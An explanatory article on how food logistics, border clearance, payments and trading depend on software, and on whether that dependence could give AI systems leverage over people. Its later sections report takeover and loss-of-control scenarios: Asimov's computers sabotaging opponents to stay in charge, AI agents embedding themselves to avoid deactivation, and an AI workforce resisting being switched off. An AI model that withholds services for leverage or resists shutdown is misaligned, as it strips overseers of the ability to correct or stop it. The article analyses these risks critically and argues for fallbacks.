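# Economic Dependence on Computing for Logistics and Trade, and the Leverage It Could Give AI

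## How computers route goods, orders and payments

Economic dependence on computing is the loss that a firm, household or country would suffer if the computer services it uses stopped, after allowing for any substitutes. Logistics and trade are a clear case, because software determines how much a shop orders, where the goods are stored, which lorry carries them, whether they may cross a border and when the supplier is paid. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether this dependence could give AI systems leverage over people. Leverage here means the ability to influence people because they would lose more than the AI systems would if the relationship ended. The answer depends partly on what the software does at each step and how much of it is AI.

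Food supply involves nearly all of these steps. *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, traces the chain from farms and fishing boats through processing and distribution to shops and caterers, with goods often stopping at several sites. In 2025 the UK produced food worth about 60% of the food it consumed, so many products also cross a border. A yoghurt in a British supermarket, for example, may have come from mainland Europe.

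### From the till to the next order

When a customer buys the yoghurt, the till reads the barcode, looks up the price and subtracts one unit from the shop's stock record. A forecasting program uses the record of past sales, which now includes this one, to estimate how many yoghurts the shop will sell over the next few days. *Retail forecasting* (Fildes, Ma and Kolassa, 2022), a review of the research, distinguishes company-wide forecasts, which guide decisions such as where to open shops, from product-level forecasts, which guide daily operations. In a presentation, Fildes said that retailers usually make daily forecasts for each store, to guide reordering, and weekly forecasts for each distribution centre, to plan the picking of goods.

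Computers produce far more sales forecasts than staff could by hand. Winkelmann, Elbracht and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted Sales of Expiring Perishables*, analysed the records of a large European grocer that forecasts sales of each chilled product in each shop every day. The data had about 20 million rows over 92 trading days, or more than 200,000 forecasts a day for one department. On 25 September 2024, for example, shop 34 opened with five units of product 579 and a forecast of 0.736 sales, and sold one. The grocer counted a fixed share of discounted sales as ordinary demand, and for about 92% of products, estimates based on its forecasts were too low on days with discounts. If the grocer counts too many discounted sales as ordinary demand, the shop orders too much and has to discount again.

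A shop that lost its sales forecasts could repeat last week's orders, which would work fairly well for products that sell steadily. This would work worst before holidays and during promotions, when recent sales are a poor predictor of demand.

An ordering program uses recorded sales to turn the forecast into a purchase. Before such programs, staff ordered by looking at the shelves. SAP (2012), a German business-software company, described the resulting mistakes in a blog post about its own ordering product. A worker might see a full shelf of a fast-selling item and order none, leaving the shelf empty for days before the next delivery. Another might forget a product because its shelf label was missing. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) examined a chain with more than 300 British shops, where the system places orders automatically and managers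 can adjust them. The 11 shops in the study each carried between about 5,800 and 18,400 products. Without the program, staff would have to walk the aisles, count the stock and send the orders some other way.

### The order-up-to rule

Ordering programs commonly use some version of an order-up-to rule. At each review the program adds up the goods on the premises and the goods on order, then subtracts any that the shop already owes to customers. Caplice, lecturing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls the result the inventory position. The program orders enough to raise that figure to a target, S:

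S = μ(L + r) + zσ√(L + r)

Here μ is mean daily demand, σ is its standard deviation (a measure of how much sales vary from day to day), L is the lead time between order and delivery, and r is the time between reviews. The safety factor z sets how much extra stock to hold. Willems (2001) derives the same formula, under the name "base stock", in the university lecture notes *Inventory Basics*.

The lead time and the review period appear together because each order has to last until the next one arrives. With daily reviews and a two-day lead time, Monday's order arrives on Wednesday and Tuesday's on Thursday, so Monday's target must cover three days of sales.

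Suppose the shop sells 100 cases a day on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Mean demand over three days is 300 cases. If daily sales are independent, the standard deviation over three days is 20 × √3, or about 34.6. A z of 2.05 gives roughly a 98% chance of reaching the next delivery without running out, if demand is normally distributed. The target is 300 + 2.05 × 34.6, or about 371 cases.

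Only about a third of that quantity is in the building. Just before a delivery the shop expects to have 71 cases left, and just after it 171, so the average is about 121. If all deliveries stop, the shop lasts about 1.2 days. If the 200 cases already on order still arrive, it lasts about 3.2. The same formula gives the effect of other choices:

| Ordering policy | Target (cases) | Average on the premises | Days of sales if all deliveries stop | Days if goods on order still arrive |
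|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily review, z = 2.05 | 371 | 121 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Daily review, z = 3 | 404 | 154 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Weekly review, z = 2.05 | 1,023 | 473 | 4.7 | 6.7 |

Raising z to 3, enough for about 99.9% of delivery cycles, adds only a third of a day of stock. Ordering weekly adds three and a half days, which nearly quadruples the stock and causes a good deal of yoghurt to spoil. Software makes daily ordering practical across thousands of products, which lets the shop hold so little stock.

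The derivation also assumes reliable supply, since Willems treats the lead time as a known constant. The safety stock covers ordinary swings in sales, but the formula has no term for a week without deliveries. Covering such a week would take about 700 more cases.

Just-in-time supply applies this thinking along the chain, delivering goods shortly before people need them so that firms hold little stock. The National Audit Office found that this lowers costs for businesses, and therefore for consumers, but makes the chain more vulnerable to disruption because shops need continuous restocking. The 1.2 days in the example covers one product in one shop, not a country's food supply, since manufacturers and cold stores also keep some stock. The UK government's *United Kingdom Food Security Report 2024* noted that some firms had moved towards larger "just in case" buffers, though it had no data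 on how many. Such buffers do not suit perishable goods.

These calculations use recorded stock, which often differs from what is on the shelf. In the shops that Rekik and colleagues studied, 64.7% of records were wrong. Most errors were small, but some persist. If the record shows three yoghurts but the shelf is empty, nobody can buy one, so the record doesn't change and the system doesn't order more. Automatic ordering therefore still needs people to count the stock. A full count raised one shop's sales by about 11% over two months, and the whole gain came from products whose records had been too high. This estimate comes from comparing two shops, so it may not hold elsewhere.

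### Warehouse, lorry and port

The order goes to a distribution centre, where a warehouse management system records the location of every pallet. The system assigns arriving goods to slots, often any that are free, and gives each worker or robot a list of items to collect, with the oldest stock first. The yoghurt may be in a different bay each week, so without the system, staff would have to search the building for the items in a shop's mixed load.

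Routing software then assigns the loads to lorries and sets the order of the stops, within limits such as vehicle size, drivers' legal hours and each shop's delivery times. A lorry could make 20 stops in about 2.4 quintillion different sequences, so programs typically start from a workable route and improve it by swapping stops rather than trying every sequence. If the software fails, a dispatcher can reuse yesterday's routes, but lorries will drive extra miles and some deliveries will be late.

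The yoghurt had to enter the country before it reached the distribution centre. In 2023, 42% of the UK's imported dairy and eggs came through Dover and the Channel Tunnel, compared with an average of 18% for all food, feed and drink, according to the UK government's food security report. Lorries drive on and off the ferries and trains on these routes, which suits goods with a short life. Container ports need more software. A terminal operating system sets where each container goes in the yard, which crane lifts it and in what order, and how the weight is spread aboard ship. Containers are stacked several high in close rows, so if a terminal lost its records, staff would have to search the stacks, and loading would slow or stop. Traders could divert some cargo to other ports, but the food security report found too little evidence to judge how easily food traffic could switch.

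### Digital clearance of food

Imported food also needs permission to enter, and for many products that permission depends on two electronic records matching. In Great Britain, the importer enters a pre-notification in one government system and a customs declaration in another. The UK government's *Importing sanitary and phytosanitary controlled goods into Great Britain*, a guide to goods under human, animal and plant health rules, describes a service that looks for the pre-notification that matches each declaration. If it finds a match, the service can clear the goods automatically once any required checks are complete. The UK government's *Preventing Sanitary and Phytosanitary (SPS) goods being unnecessarily held* was written in response to cases of goods being held at the border, and it warns importers against mistakes such as leaving a pre-notification in draft. Goods can also be held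 because a reference number is missing, according to the UK government's *Import high risk food and feed of non-animal origin from the EU*. Other UK government guidance explains that drivers at some ports check another system to find out whether officials want to inspect the load.

The requirement varies by product. Under the border model that Britain phased in during 2024, low-risk animal products routinely need only the electronic pre-notification, and low-risk fruit and vegetables do not need even that.

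The United States has required advance notice of imported food since December 2003. The US Food and Drug Administration's rule *Prior Notice of Imported Food* (2008) requires importers to submit the notice electronically at least eight hours before arrival by water, four by air or rail, and two by road. Officials may refuse food that arrives without adequate notice, and refused food must stay in storage even if it is safe.

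American importers also have a fallback, meaning a tested way to keep a service going, often by hand, when its normal computer system is down. If the link to the customs system fails, the FDA directs them to its own web portal. If the portal fails too, the FDA must accept notices in whatever format it deems appropriate, under the Code of Federal Regulations. Before a nine-hour shutdown of the link between the two agencies in January 2022, U.S. Customs and Border Protection told importers that their entries would wait until service returned and that they could use the portal for notices in the meantime. These arrangements would get importers through a short interruption, but the portal is itself a computer system, and permission to use another format does not prove that port staff could handle a normal day's traffic that way.

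Alzuhair (2026), in *Replacing humans with machines is leaving truckloads of food stranded and unusable*, makes the much broader claim that food no digital system can confirm "cannot be released, insured, sold, or legally distributed". The border rules support the part about release, for the imports they cover. The article, an opinion piece by a doctoral candidate, cites no law or contract to support the parts about insurance and domestic sale. Alzuhair argues more persuasively that firms treat manual procedures as a cost, gradually abandon them and stop training staff to override the system. A paper procedure that nobody has practised is not a fallback in the sense used above.

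### Satellite timing and payment

Lorries, ships and some port machinery find their position by satellite, using systems such as the US Global Positioning System (GPS). Each satellite broadcasts the time from an atomic clock. A receiver compares the signals from at least four satellites to calculate its position and the time. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so the clocks must be extremely accurate. Without the signal, a driver can still follow road signs and will probably deliver the goods, but dispatchers lose live tracking, and equipment that steers by satellite slows or stops.

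The less visible use is timing. Mobile networks, electricity grids and financial exchanges use satellite time to keep distant machines synchronized. Many have backup clocks that stay accurate enough for hours or days, so a loss of signal may go unnoticed unless it lasts longer than that.

When the customer pays by card, the shop's terminal sends a request through the shop's payment processor and the card network to the customer's bank. The bank checks the account and approves or refuses the payment, usually within seconds. Later, the banks exchange records of what each owes (clearing) and then transfer the money (settlement). If the connection fails, some terminals can accept small payments and submit them afterwards, and the shop can take cash as long as it has change and customers have notes.

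Payment to the supplier takes longer. The retailer's accounting software compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice, and schedules a bank transfer if they agree. A failure in this process does not empty shelves the same day, but it becomes serious when suppliers can no longer afford wages and fuel.

### Electronic trading

Exchanges help set the price of the grain that feeds the cows and of the diesel in the lorry. An exchange's central computer keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a quantity. Suppose sellers of a wheat contract offer 50 lots at £200 a tonne and 50 more at £201, while the highest bid is £199. No trade happens until someone accepts the other side's price. A buyer who then orders 70 lots at the best available price gets 50 at £200 and 20 at £201. When two sellers offer the same price, most exchanges fill the earlier offer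 first. An algorithmic trader uses a program to choose the price, size and timing of orders, with no person approving each one. Some of these programs split a large order into small pieces so that it moves the price less. Market makers continually offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the gap between the two prices. Other traders look for the same asset at different prices on different exchanges. If the central computer stops, trading on that exchange stops, but wheat that a miller has already bought can still be delivered.

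### How much of this is AI

Most of the chain is ordinary software, which follows rules that programmers wrote in advance. This includes the till's subtraction, the customs match and the exchange's order book. Optimisation software, such as that used for vehicle routing, searches many possible plans for a good one within stated limits. Machine learning derives its rule from past data, and a grocery business would naturally use it to forecast demand. *The invisible hand*, by McKinsey, a consultancy that advises retailers, describes ordering software that learns from data and often weighs more than 50 factors for each product and store. An AI agent can take actions through other software as well as answer questions.

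*Flowr* (2026), a design for supermarket chains, shows what agents might do. One agent, built on a language model, forecasts demand for each product in each shop from sales records, loyalty-card histories and the calendar of holidays and promotions. It passes its forecasts to a second agent that monitors stock and a third that places orders. *Flowr* argues that the forecasting agent is needed because people with spreadsheets cannot work at this level of detail. That is true, but spreadsheets are a weak baseline, because the grocer in the study by Winkelmann and colleagues already had daily forecasts for every chilled product in every shop.

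Most of this dependence predates modern AI. Electronic notice for American food imports dates from 2003, and the order-up-to rule was standard teaching by 2001. Winkelmann and colleagues write that many retailers still forecast with basic statistical methods and staff judgement. However, they take this from a 2019 review, and AI's share of the work has been changing since.

For now, losing the AI would therefore do much less damage than losing the computers. A grocer who switched off a machine-learning forecast could use last week's sales in the order-up-to rule instead and keep trading, with more waste and more gaps on the shelves. The same grocer has no comparable substitute for the stock record, the order messages or the card network, none of which requires machine learning. The difference would shrink if firms put AI agents in charge of these ordinary systems and let go of the staff who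 used to run them.

### Critical infrastructure and the spread of failure

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm security, the economy, health or safety. The UK counts food among its 13 critical infrastructure sectors. The National Audit Office found that the government's database of critical assets contains no specific food sites, because the responsible department had judged that no single site was critical enough. Officials began to reconsider that judgement in late 2025. It is reasonable if depots fail one at a time and a neighbouring depot can take over the work.

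It is less reasonable for a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a component, a supplier or a method. Flour is a physical example. British law requires millers to add calcium carbonate to most wheat flour, and the UK government's food security report found that all of it came from a single quarry site in France. Some larger mills take one or two tanker loads a week. If the quarry stopped, all the mills would run short at about the same time, no matter how many there were. Depots that run the same warehouse program, or rent computers from the same cloud provider, could likewise fail together because of a faulty update.

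A cascade is a failure that spreads to other systems because they depend on the one that failed. Fertiliser plants also produce carbon dioxide, which abattoirs use to stun animals and drinks makers use to make drinks fizzy. When natural gas is expensive, fertiliser production falls, which can reduce the supply of carbon dioxide. A shortage in 2022 disrupted slaughter for months and also affected brewers and packaging firms. Substitutes were scarce, partly because suppliers often own the equipment used to deliver the carbon dioxide.

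A single fault can shut down many sites at once and then disrupt the businesses that depend on them. A bad update might disable a hundred warehouses in the same hour, and the shops they supply would then use up their stock in about a day, even though their own tills still worked. A spare warehouse that runs the same program would protect against a fire in one building but not against the bad update.

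## When dependence gives one side power over another

Dependence gives someone leverage when they control the supply and can bear a break in it better than the people who rely on it. A shop whose shelves empty a day after its warehouse software fails depends heavily on that software, but that alone does not give anyone power over the shop. Farmers, for example, depend on rain, and nobody can bargain with them by threatening to withhold it. Sociologists and students of international trade worked out most of this reasoning from cases unrelated to AI.

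### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relationship and not to a person. Someone may dominate one colleague and defer to another, so the word "powerful" means little until one adds over whom. Emerson, a sociologist, defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

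P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence on A rises with the value B places on what A supplies, and falls as it becomes easier for B to get it elsewhere. An alternative is weaker if switching to it is expensive or slow, as when a rival supplier needs a year to install a system. Emerson gave no formula for combining value and alternatives, and left that to experiment. One of his examples is a group of home builders who can borrow from only one lender. If a second lender opens, the builders still need as much money, but the first lender has less power over them.

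The builders also have some power over the lender, because the lender needs borrowers. The lender's advantage is its power over the builders minus their power over it. When two partners need each other badly and equally, each has a great deal of power over the other, but neither has an advantage.

Emerson listed four ways to even out an unequal relationship. The weaker side can care less about what the stronger side provides, find other sources, make the stronger side value the relationship more, or join with others so that the stronger side has nobody else to turn to. A firm worried about a software supplier could use the software for fewer tasks, build a fallback, become a more valuable customer, or negotiate jointly with other customers. In two experiments he reported, people conformed more to a group when they cared about it more, and less when other groups accepted them. These results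 support the theory for small groups, which differ considerably from industries and states.

### Trade and network hubs

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman examined how Nazi Germany arranged its economy to gain leverage over its neighbours, according to the economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Geoeconomics and Rethinking the Logic of Trade* (2026). Hirschman rejected the view that trade is politically harmless because both sides enter it freely and gain from it. Suppose a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbour that gets only 2% of its imports from it. Both gain from the trade, but ending it would cause a depression in the small country and a minor inconvenience in the large one.

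Harvard Gazette's *When Global Trade Is About More Than Money* (2025) describes how the economists Yang and Liu recently tested Hirschman's predictions. They measured how much influence each country could gain by threatening to disrupt trade. China had outsized influence over its trading partners, and the United States had less than expected for the size of its economy.

Hirschman's reasoning concerns pairs of countries. *Weaponised Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines whole networks, in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. Its main example is SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment instructions. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a messaging system that one New York bank was developing. Each bank that joined made SWIFT more useful to the others, and the banks came to depend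 on it, though nobody had designed it as a weapon. By 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions.

A state with authority over a hub can watch the traffic that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state needs laws and institutions that let it give the orders, not just a hub on its territory. The United States and its European allies could use SWIFT in both ways, as long as they agreed. The United States could also collect information from the internet companies on its soil, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that they cut another country off. Farrell and Newman wrote in a later Foreign Affairs essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, that other powers now have chokepoints of their own.

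### A worked example

Suppose that a firm loses £50 million for every week it goes without its ordering system, and that replacing the system takes five weeks. A sudden stoppage would cost £250 million. Leaving aside the price of the new system, that is the most the firm would give up to avoid the stoppage. In general:

loss = L × T × (1 − f)

Here L is the weekly loss, T is the number of weeks until a replacement is running, and f is the share of the work that a fallback can cover. If staff can do 80% of the work by hand, the loss falls to 50 × 5 × 0.2, or £50 million. The firm's dependence has fallen by four-fifths, even though it uses the system as heavily as before.

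Warning time also matters, and a threat loses some of its force by giving the firm time to prepare. If the supplier threatens to cut the firm off in three weeks and the firm starts work on a replacement at once, it would be without a system for only two weeks, at a cost of £100 million.

The supplier would also lose something, say £80 million, because this contract would end and other customers would leave when they heard why. Economists have a standard way to account for both sides' losses in bargaining, and *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies it to people and AI. Each side has a disagreement point, which is what it would get if the two failed to agree. Under a rule the mathematician John Nash proposed, the two sides settle on the deal that maximises the product of their gains over those points.

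If the firm pays p million pounds to keep the service, it is 250 − p better off than in a stoppage, and the supplier is 80 + p better off. The product is largest when the two gains are equal, so p = (250 − 80) / 2 = 85. The firm would pay £85 million, about a third of the most it could be willing to pay. The other cases follow in the same way (all figures are in millions of pounds):

| Firm's position | Firm's loss | Supplier's loss | Supplier's advantage | Predicted payment |
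|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback, no warning | 250 | 80 | 170 | 85 to the supplier |
| Three weeks' warning | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10 to the supplier |
| Fallback for 80% of the work | 50 | 80 | −30 | 15 to the firm |
| Fallback and warning | 20 | 80 | −60 | 30 to the firm |

With the fallback in place, the firm can ask for a discount, even though a stoppage would still cost it £50 million.

Nash's rule assumes that both sides expect a cut-off if they cannot agree. The firm might doubt that, because once it has refused to pay, the supplier would lose £80 million by carrying out the threat and gain nothing, unless the supplier wanted to frighten other customers. If the firm puts the chance of a cut-off at one in five, its expected loss without a fallback is £50 million, and it should refuse any larger demand. The supplier's own losses therefore both lower the price it can get and make its threat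 harder to believe.

The size of each side's financial loss is an imperfect measure of who can hold out longer. A loss of £80 million might bankrupt a small supplier in a month, while a large firm with plenty of cash could survive a loss of £250 million.

### Threats between states

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Krugman, 2026) lists recent attempts by governments to use trade as a threat, including China's restrictions on rare earths, American tariffs on Canada, and Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz. These attempts differed considerably in force. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) proposes that a true chokepoint exists only when one supplier has close to a monopoly, buyers have no short-term substitute, and exploiting it does little harm to the side that does so.

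Medical masks gave China little lasting leverage because the United States could make its own. In January 2020 the United States bought about three-quarters of its masks from China, which then curbed exports to protect its own supply. The shortage was severe, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. Rare earths are much harder to replace, since a typical mine takes nine years to start producing. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman cites an estimate by government researchers that losing 30% of the supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cost the American economy more than $600 billion. That figure is a projection and may be well off, but it would have to be more than 100 times too high for the American loss to be as small as China's export earnings.

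The US tariffs on Canada show how a threat can also hurt the side making it. Canada sends more than 75% of its exports to the United States and could not quickly sell them elsewhere. But American refineries and power grids rely on Canadian supplies, and one economist estimated that a 25% tariff would cost about $700 per American household. The US government exempted most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 the effective tariff rate was 3.1%.

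One side can easily misjudge how difficult or damaging it would be for the other to carry out a threat. Iran attacked a few ships in the Strait of Hormuz with cheap drones and missiles, and other countries' tankers stayed away while its own kept sailing. Analysts had assumed that Iran would not close the strait, because it would need to lay many mines and it exported its own oil by the same route.

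Leverage also weakens with use, according to Fishman, because each threat gives others a reason to find alternatives. After the United States restricted Russian firms' access to its financial system in 2014, China built its own payment network, which now has about 1,700 participating institutions. The network is much smaller than SWIFT, but it would give China a partial fallback if the United States cut the country off from the dollar.

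### Conditions for AI leverage

Emerson, Hirschman, and Farrell and Newman wrote about people and states. Extending their reasoning to AI is an inference that none of them made. If it holds, an AI system would have leverage over people only when all four of these conditions were met:

1. The system can withhold or disrupt a service that people value.
2. People have no quick substitute.
3. The system can endure the break better than people can.
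4. The system, or someone directing it, would use this position to get something.

Whether an AI system can withhold a service depends on its access to other systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that intelligence does not by itself bring economic or institutional power, and that a system with read-only access to a database cannot change it. A forecasting model that only sends figures to an ordering program could send bad figures, but it could not stop the lorries. An AI agent with the passwords to the ordering and payment systems might be able to stop them.

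Substitutes for an AI system include other AI systems. If one copy of a model stopped placing orders, a grocer could start a fresh copy or switch to another company's model. But a fresh copy would help only if it behaved differently, and copies of one model might all stop for the same reason (a common-mode failure).

An AI system has no wages or profits to lose, so its losses from a break are harder to determine. Mohseni treats a system's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does, with no claim about its inner life, and measures its loss as lost progress towards the goal it acts on. By that measure, a system that needed people to run its power stations would lose a great deal in a break. But a system that expected its operators to shut it down anyway would have little left to lose, so its threat of a break would be easier to believe.

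Mohseni points out that if an AI system has no goals of its own, the other party in the bargain is whoever controls it. The leverage would then belong to a company or a government. It is easy to confuse the AI with its controller. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), for example, applies Emerson's theory to a person whose AI assistant remembers years of plans and preferences. The person cannot take that record to another provider, and so comes to depend on the assistant more than it depends on them. But the provider sets the price and the terms, so the provider currently gains most of the power.

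Dependence can also leave people with less to fall back on than they had before. Suppose a firm made £100 million a year when clerks placed its orders, and makes £120 million with an AI system. It has since dismissed the clerks, so without the system it would make £40 million. The firm would accept a deal that left it with £60 million, which is more than it would make without the system but much less than it made with the clerks. In Mohseni's model, the same can happen between people and AI as a whole. The two sides don't need to negotiate explicitly, as long as each side's actions affect the other.

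### Reluctance without a threat

People may keep a harmful system running even if nobody threatens them. Suppose managers discover that an AI ordering system has started paying false invoices, and they expect these to cost £100 million in the five weeks it would take to install a replacement. Switching the system off today would cost £250 million in lost trade, so they leave it on. If they had a fallback that could do 80% of the work, switching the system off would cost £50 million, so they would do it immediately.

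In this case, the firm's lack of a quick substitute is enough, even if the system wants nothing and would endure a break no better than the firm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that an institution's dependence can keep an AI process going even if the system has no desire for self-preservation. The claim that people could not switch AI off without unacceptable losses requires only this kind of reluctance, whereas a claim that AI could extort concessions requires all four conditions.

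The reluctance is strongest when a fault calls for an immediate stop. If the harm builds slowly, the managers can install the replacement while the old system is still running and avoid most of the lost trade.

A fallback protects against both threats and reluctance, but firms have to pay for it even in years when nothing goes wrong. In the example, the fallback saves £200 million in a stoppage. That makes it worth up to £10 million a year to a firm that expects a stoppage once in 20 years, but at most £2 million a year to a firm that expects one once a century, which may let the fallback lapse. These figures exclude the value of being able to switch off a system that misbehaves.

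## The view that people could not afford to switch AI off

Managers who keep a fraudulent ordering system running because they have no substitute may be making a reasonable choice for their firm. Some writers on AI risk expect whole societies to end up in the same position. They expect people to hand essential work to AI willingly, because it does the work better, and later to find that they cannot bear the consequences of taking it back, even if AI never threatens anyone.

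### Earlier versions of the idea

The worry is older than computers. Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) includes an imaginary treatise which argues that people stripped of all their machines would "become extinct in six weeks". The treatise therefore recommends that people destroy only the machines they can do without, but all of those, before they become more dependent on machines.

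In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers manage the world economy. They start to make small mistakes, and a political leader notices that these keep harming people who oppose the computers. The robot expert Susan Calvin concludes that the computers are doing this on purpose, to stay in charge, because humanity would suffer without them. She suspects that people are better off with the computers in control.

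Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people and wounded many others in a 17-year bombing campaign, wrote a later version of this view that does not require the machines to scheme. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted it at length. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning.

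Kaczynski expected people to drift into dependence on machines by letting them make more decisions, because the machines' decisions brought better results. Eventually the decisions that kept society running would become too complex for people to make, and people would depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". On this account, people would lose what the machines produce and would not understand the work well enough to take it over.

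### How willing adoption could become hard to reverse

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out the argument step by step. MIRI campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at all intellectual work. The essay has one author and does not represent the whole institute's views.

The argument begins with how firms choose software. In 2016 Google used AI to cut its server-cooling energy by 40%. Competitors soon treat such savings as normal, and engineers design new systems assuming that AI will be available. Firms also tend to switch to a better model when one appears. An AI system capable enough to endanger humanity would probably be the best of its time, so the essay concludes that it would already be running much of the economy.

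The essay then compares two investment firms that use equally good AI to trade shares. One has a team work out the reasons for each recommendation before anyone acts on it. The other follows the recommendations blindly. If the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm will make far more money, because it can complete hundreds or thousands more trades a day. The essay predicts that the same will happen in other industries, with cautious firms losing business to less cautious ones.

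Meanwhile, removing AI becomes more harmful. Suppose a hospital saves 100 lives a week before it adopts AI and 200 afterwards. Saving 100 was once acceptable, but removing the AI would now mean letting 100 more patients die every week. If the staff had forgotten their former methods, the hospital might not even save the original 100.

A higher cost of removal also means that people need stronger evidence of danger before they act. Suppose the managers of the firm with the ordering system suspect that it will cause £1 billion of damage, which they could prevent by switching it off today. Switching it off makes financial sense only if the chance of the damage exceeds the cost of stopping divided by £1 billion. By the earlier formula for the cost of a stoppage, the required chance rises as the firm hands over more work:

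| Stage of adoption | Weekly loss (£m) | Weeks to replace | Share staff can do by hand | Cost of stopping (£m) | Chance of damage needed to justify stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm still has its clerks | 50 | 5 | 80% | 50 | 5% |
| Half the clerks have left | 50 | 5 | 40% | 150 | 15% |
| No clerks remain | 50 | 5 | 0% | 250 | 25% |
| The system also runs warehouses and payments | 80 | 10 | 0% | 800 | 80% |

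Managers who still had their clerks could switch an AI system off on a mild suspicion that it was unsafe, but once they had also handed over warehouses and payments, they would need to be fairly sure. The MIRI essay predicts that some reasonable-sounding experts will always say a system is safe.

A nationwide shutdown would also require agreement. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars in lost production and put lives at risk. President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. Shutting down a dangerous AI system would take longer and involve many countries, and people would have to agree that the danger was real.

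The Edison case is weak evidence, because the blackout would only have been a gesture of respect. People might accept much more disruption to avoid a disaster, and cases in which governments or firms have shut down a network or an AI system are a better guide. The essay acknowledges the difference in motive. It also suggests that people are arguably already as dependent on AI as Americans were on electricity in 1931. That is doubtful for food logistics, where a grocer who lost a machine-learning forecast could still order based on last week's sales.

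In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a much later stage, in which people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce would be powerful enough to stop them from taking it back. Nearly all workers in the economy would by then be AI systems, and they would not want the change reversed. This scenario goes further than the hospital example because the AI systems in it would resist.

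### Selection for systems that are hard to remove

AI systems could become hard to remove even if nobody planned it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI development meets the conditions for evolution by natural selection because AI systems differ, new ones inherit features from old ones, and some features help a system spread. Hendrycks counts being difficult to switch off among those features. Operators are more likely to deactivate a system that is easy to switch off than one that is tightly integrated into daily operations. If the integrated system stays in use, later systems are more likely to resemble it.

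Suppose firms use 50 systems that are easy to remove and 50 that are deeply embedded. Each year they remove 20% of the remaining easy ones and 5% of the remaining embedded ones. After ten years, about 5 easy systems and 30 embedded ones are left. The embedded share has risen from half to 85%, even though no system in the example has a goal of its own.

Hendrycks also expects some AI agents to embed themselves in power grids, financial systems or people's personal lives to avoid deactivation. This claim needs more support because it assumes that some agents will act to preserve themselves. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the evolutionary argument and concludes that AI could extend its influence over people in ways they cannot reverse, but it draws heavily on the earlier paper, so it adds little independent support.

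Buyers can select in the opposite direction, since a firm that fears being tied to one supplier will prefer a system it can easily replace. The MIRI essay notes that AI reduces switching costs because it can convert old data and rebuild software in the background. A grocer might therefore be able to move cheaply from one company's AI to another's, but this would not help if the grocer had to stop using AI altogether.

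*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that managers who depend on an embedded system may still have legal authority over it and physical access to the machines. Neither helps them much unless they can run the service without the system.

### Losing influence without a shutdown crisis

People might also lose control without trying to switch AI off. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. People influence these institutions openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The need for workers also affects what the institutions do, though people tend not to notice because that need has always been there.

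Farmers, drivers and baristas help supply a cup of coffee because they want to earn money, and the customer can buy it because they have earned money too. In the United States, pay for labour accounts for about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending for about 70%. If AI did most of the work, much less money would go to workers, and firms would have less reason to produce what workers want.

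Kulveit and colleagues do not present this case in terms of Emerson's equation, but it fits, since people's power over a government equals the government's dependence on them. A government funded by taxes on wages loses revenue when workers strike or emigrate. If taxes on AI companies funded it instead, it would lose much less, so it would have less reason to give citizens a say. In this account, people lose leverage because withholding their work no longer does much harm, even if AI systems never threaten to withhold theirs.

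Kulveit and colleagues, like the MIRI essay, attribute the change to competition, but they add that the change can start before AI is able to do a job. If young people expect AI to plan lorry routes in ten years, few will train as dispatchers, and firms will spend less on teaching them. The shortage of dispatchers then gives firms another reason to use AI.

People might remain rich, living on shares or government payments, while having less and less say in what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looked wealthy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or the supply chains that bring their food might no longer be maintained.

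*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a process involving many AI systems and no single defining event. If so, people would have no obvious moment to attempt a shutdown. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and give a reliable food supply as an example of something people care about. By that definition, people can lose control when AI disrupts something they rely on, even if no AI system gains control of anything.

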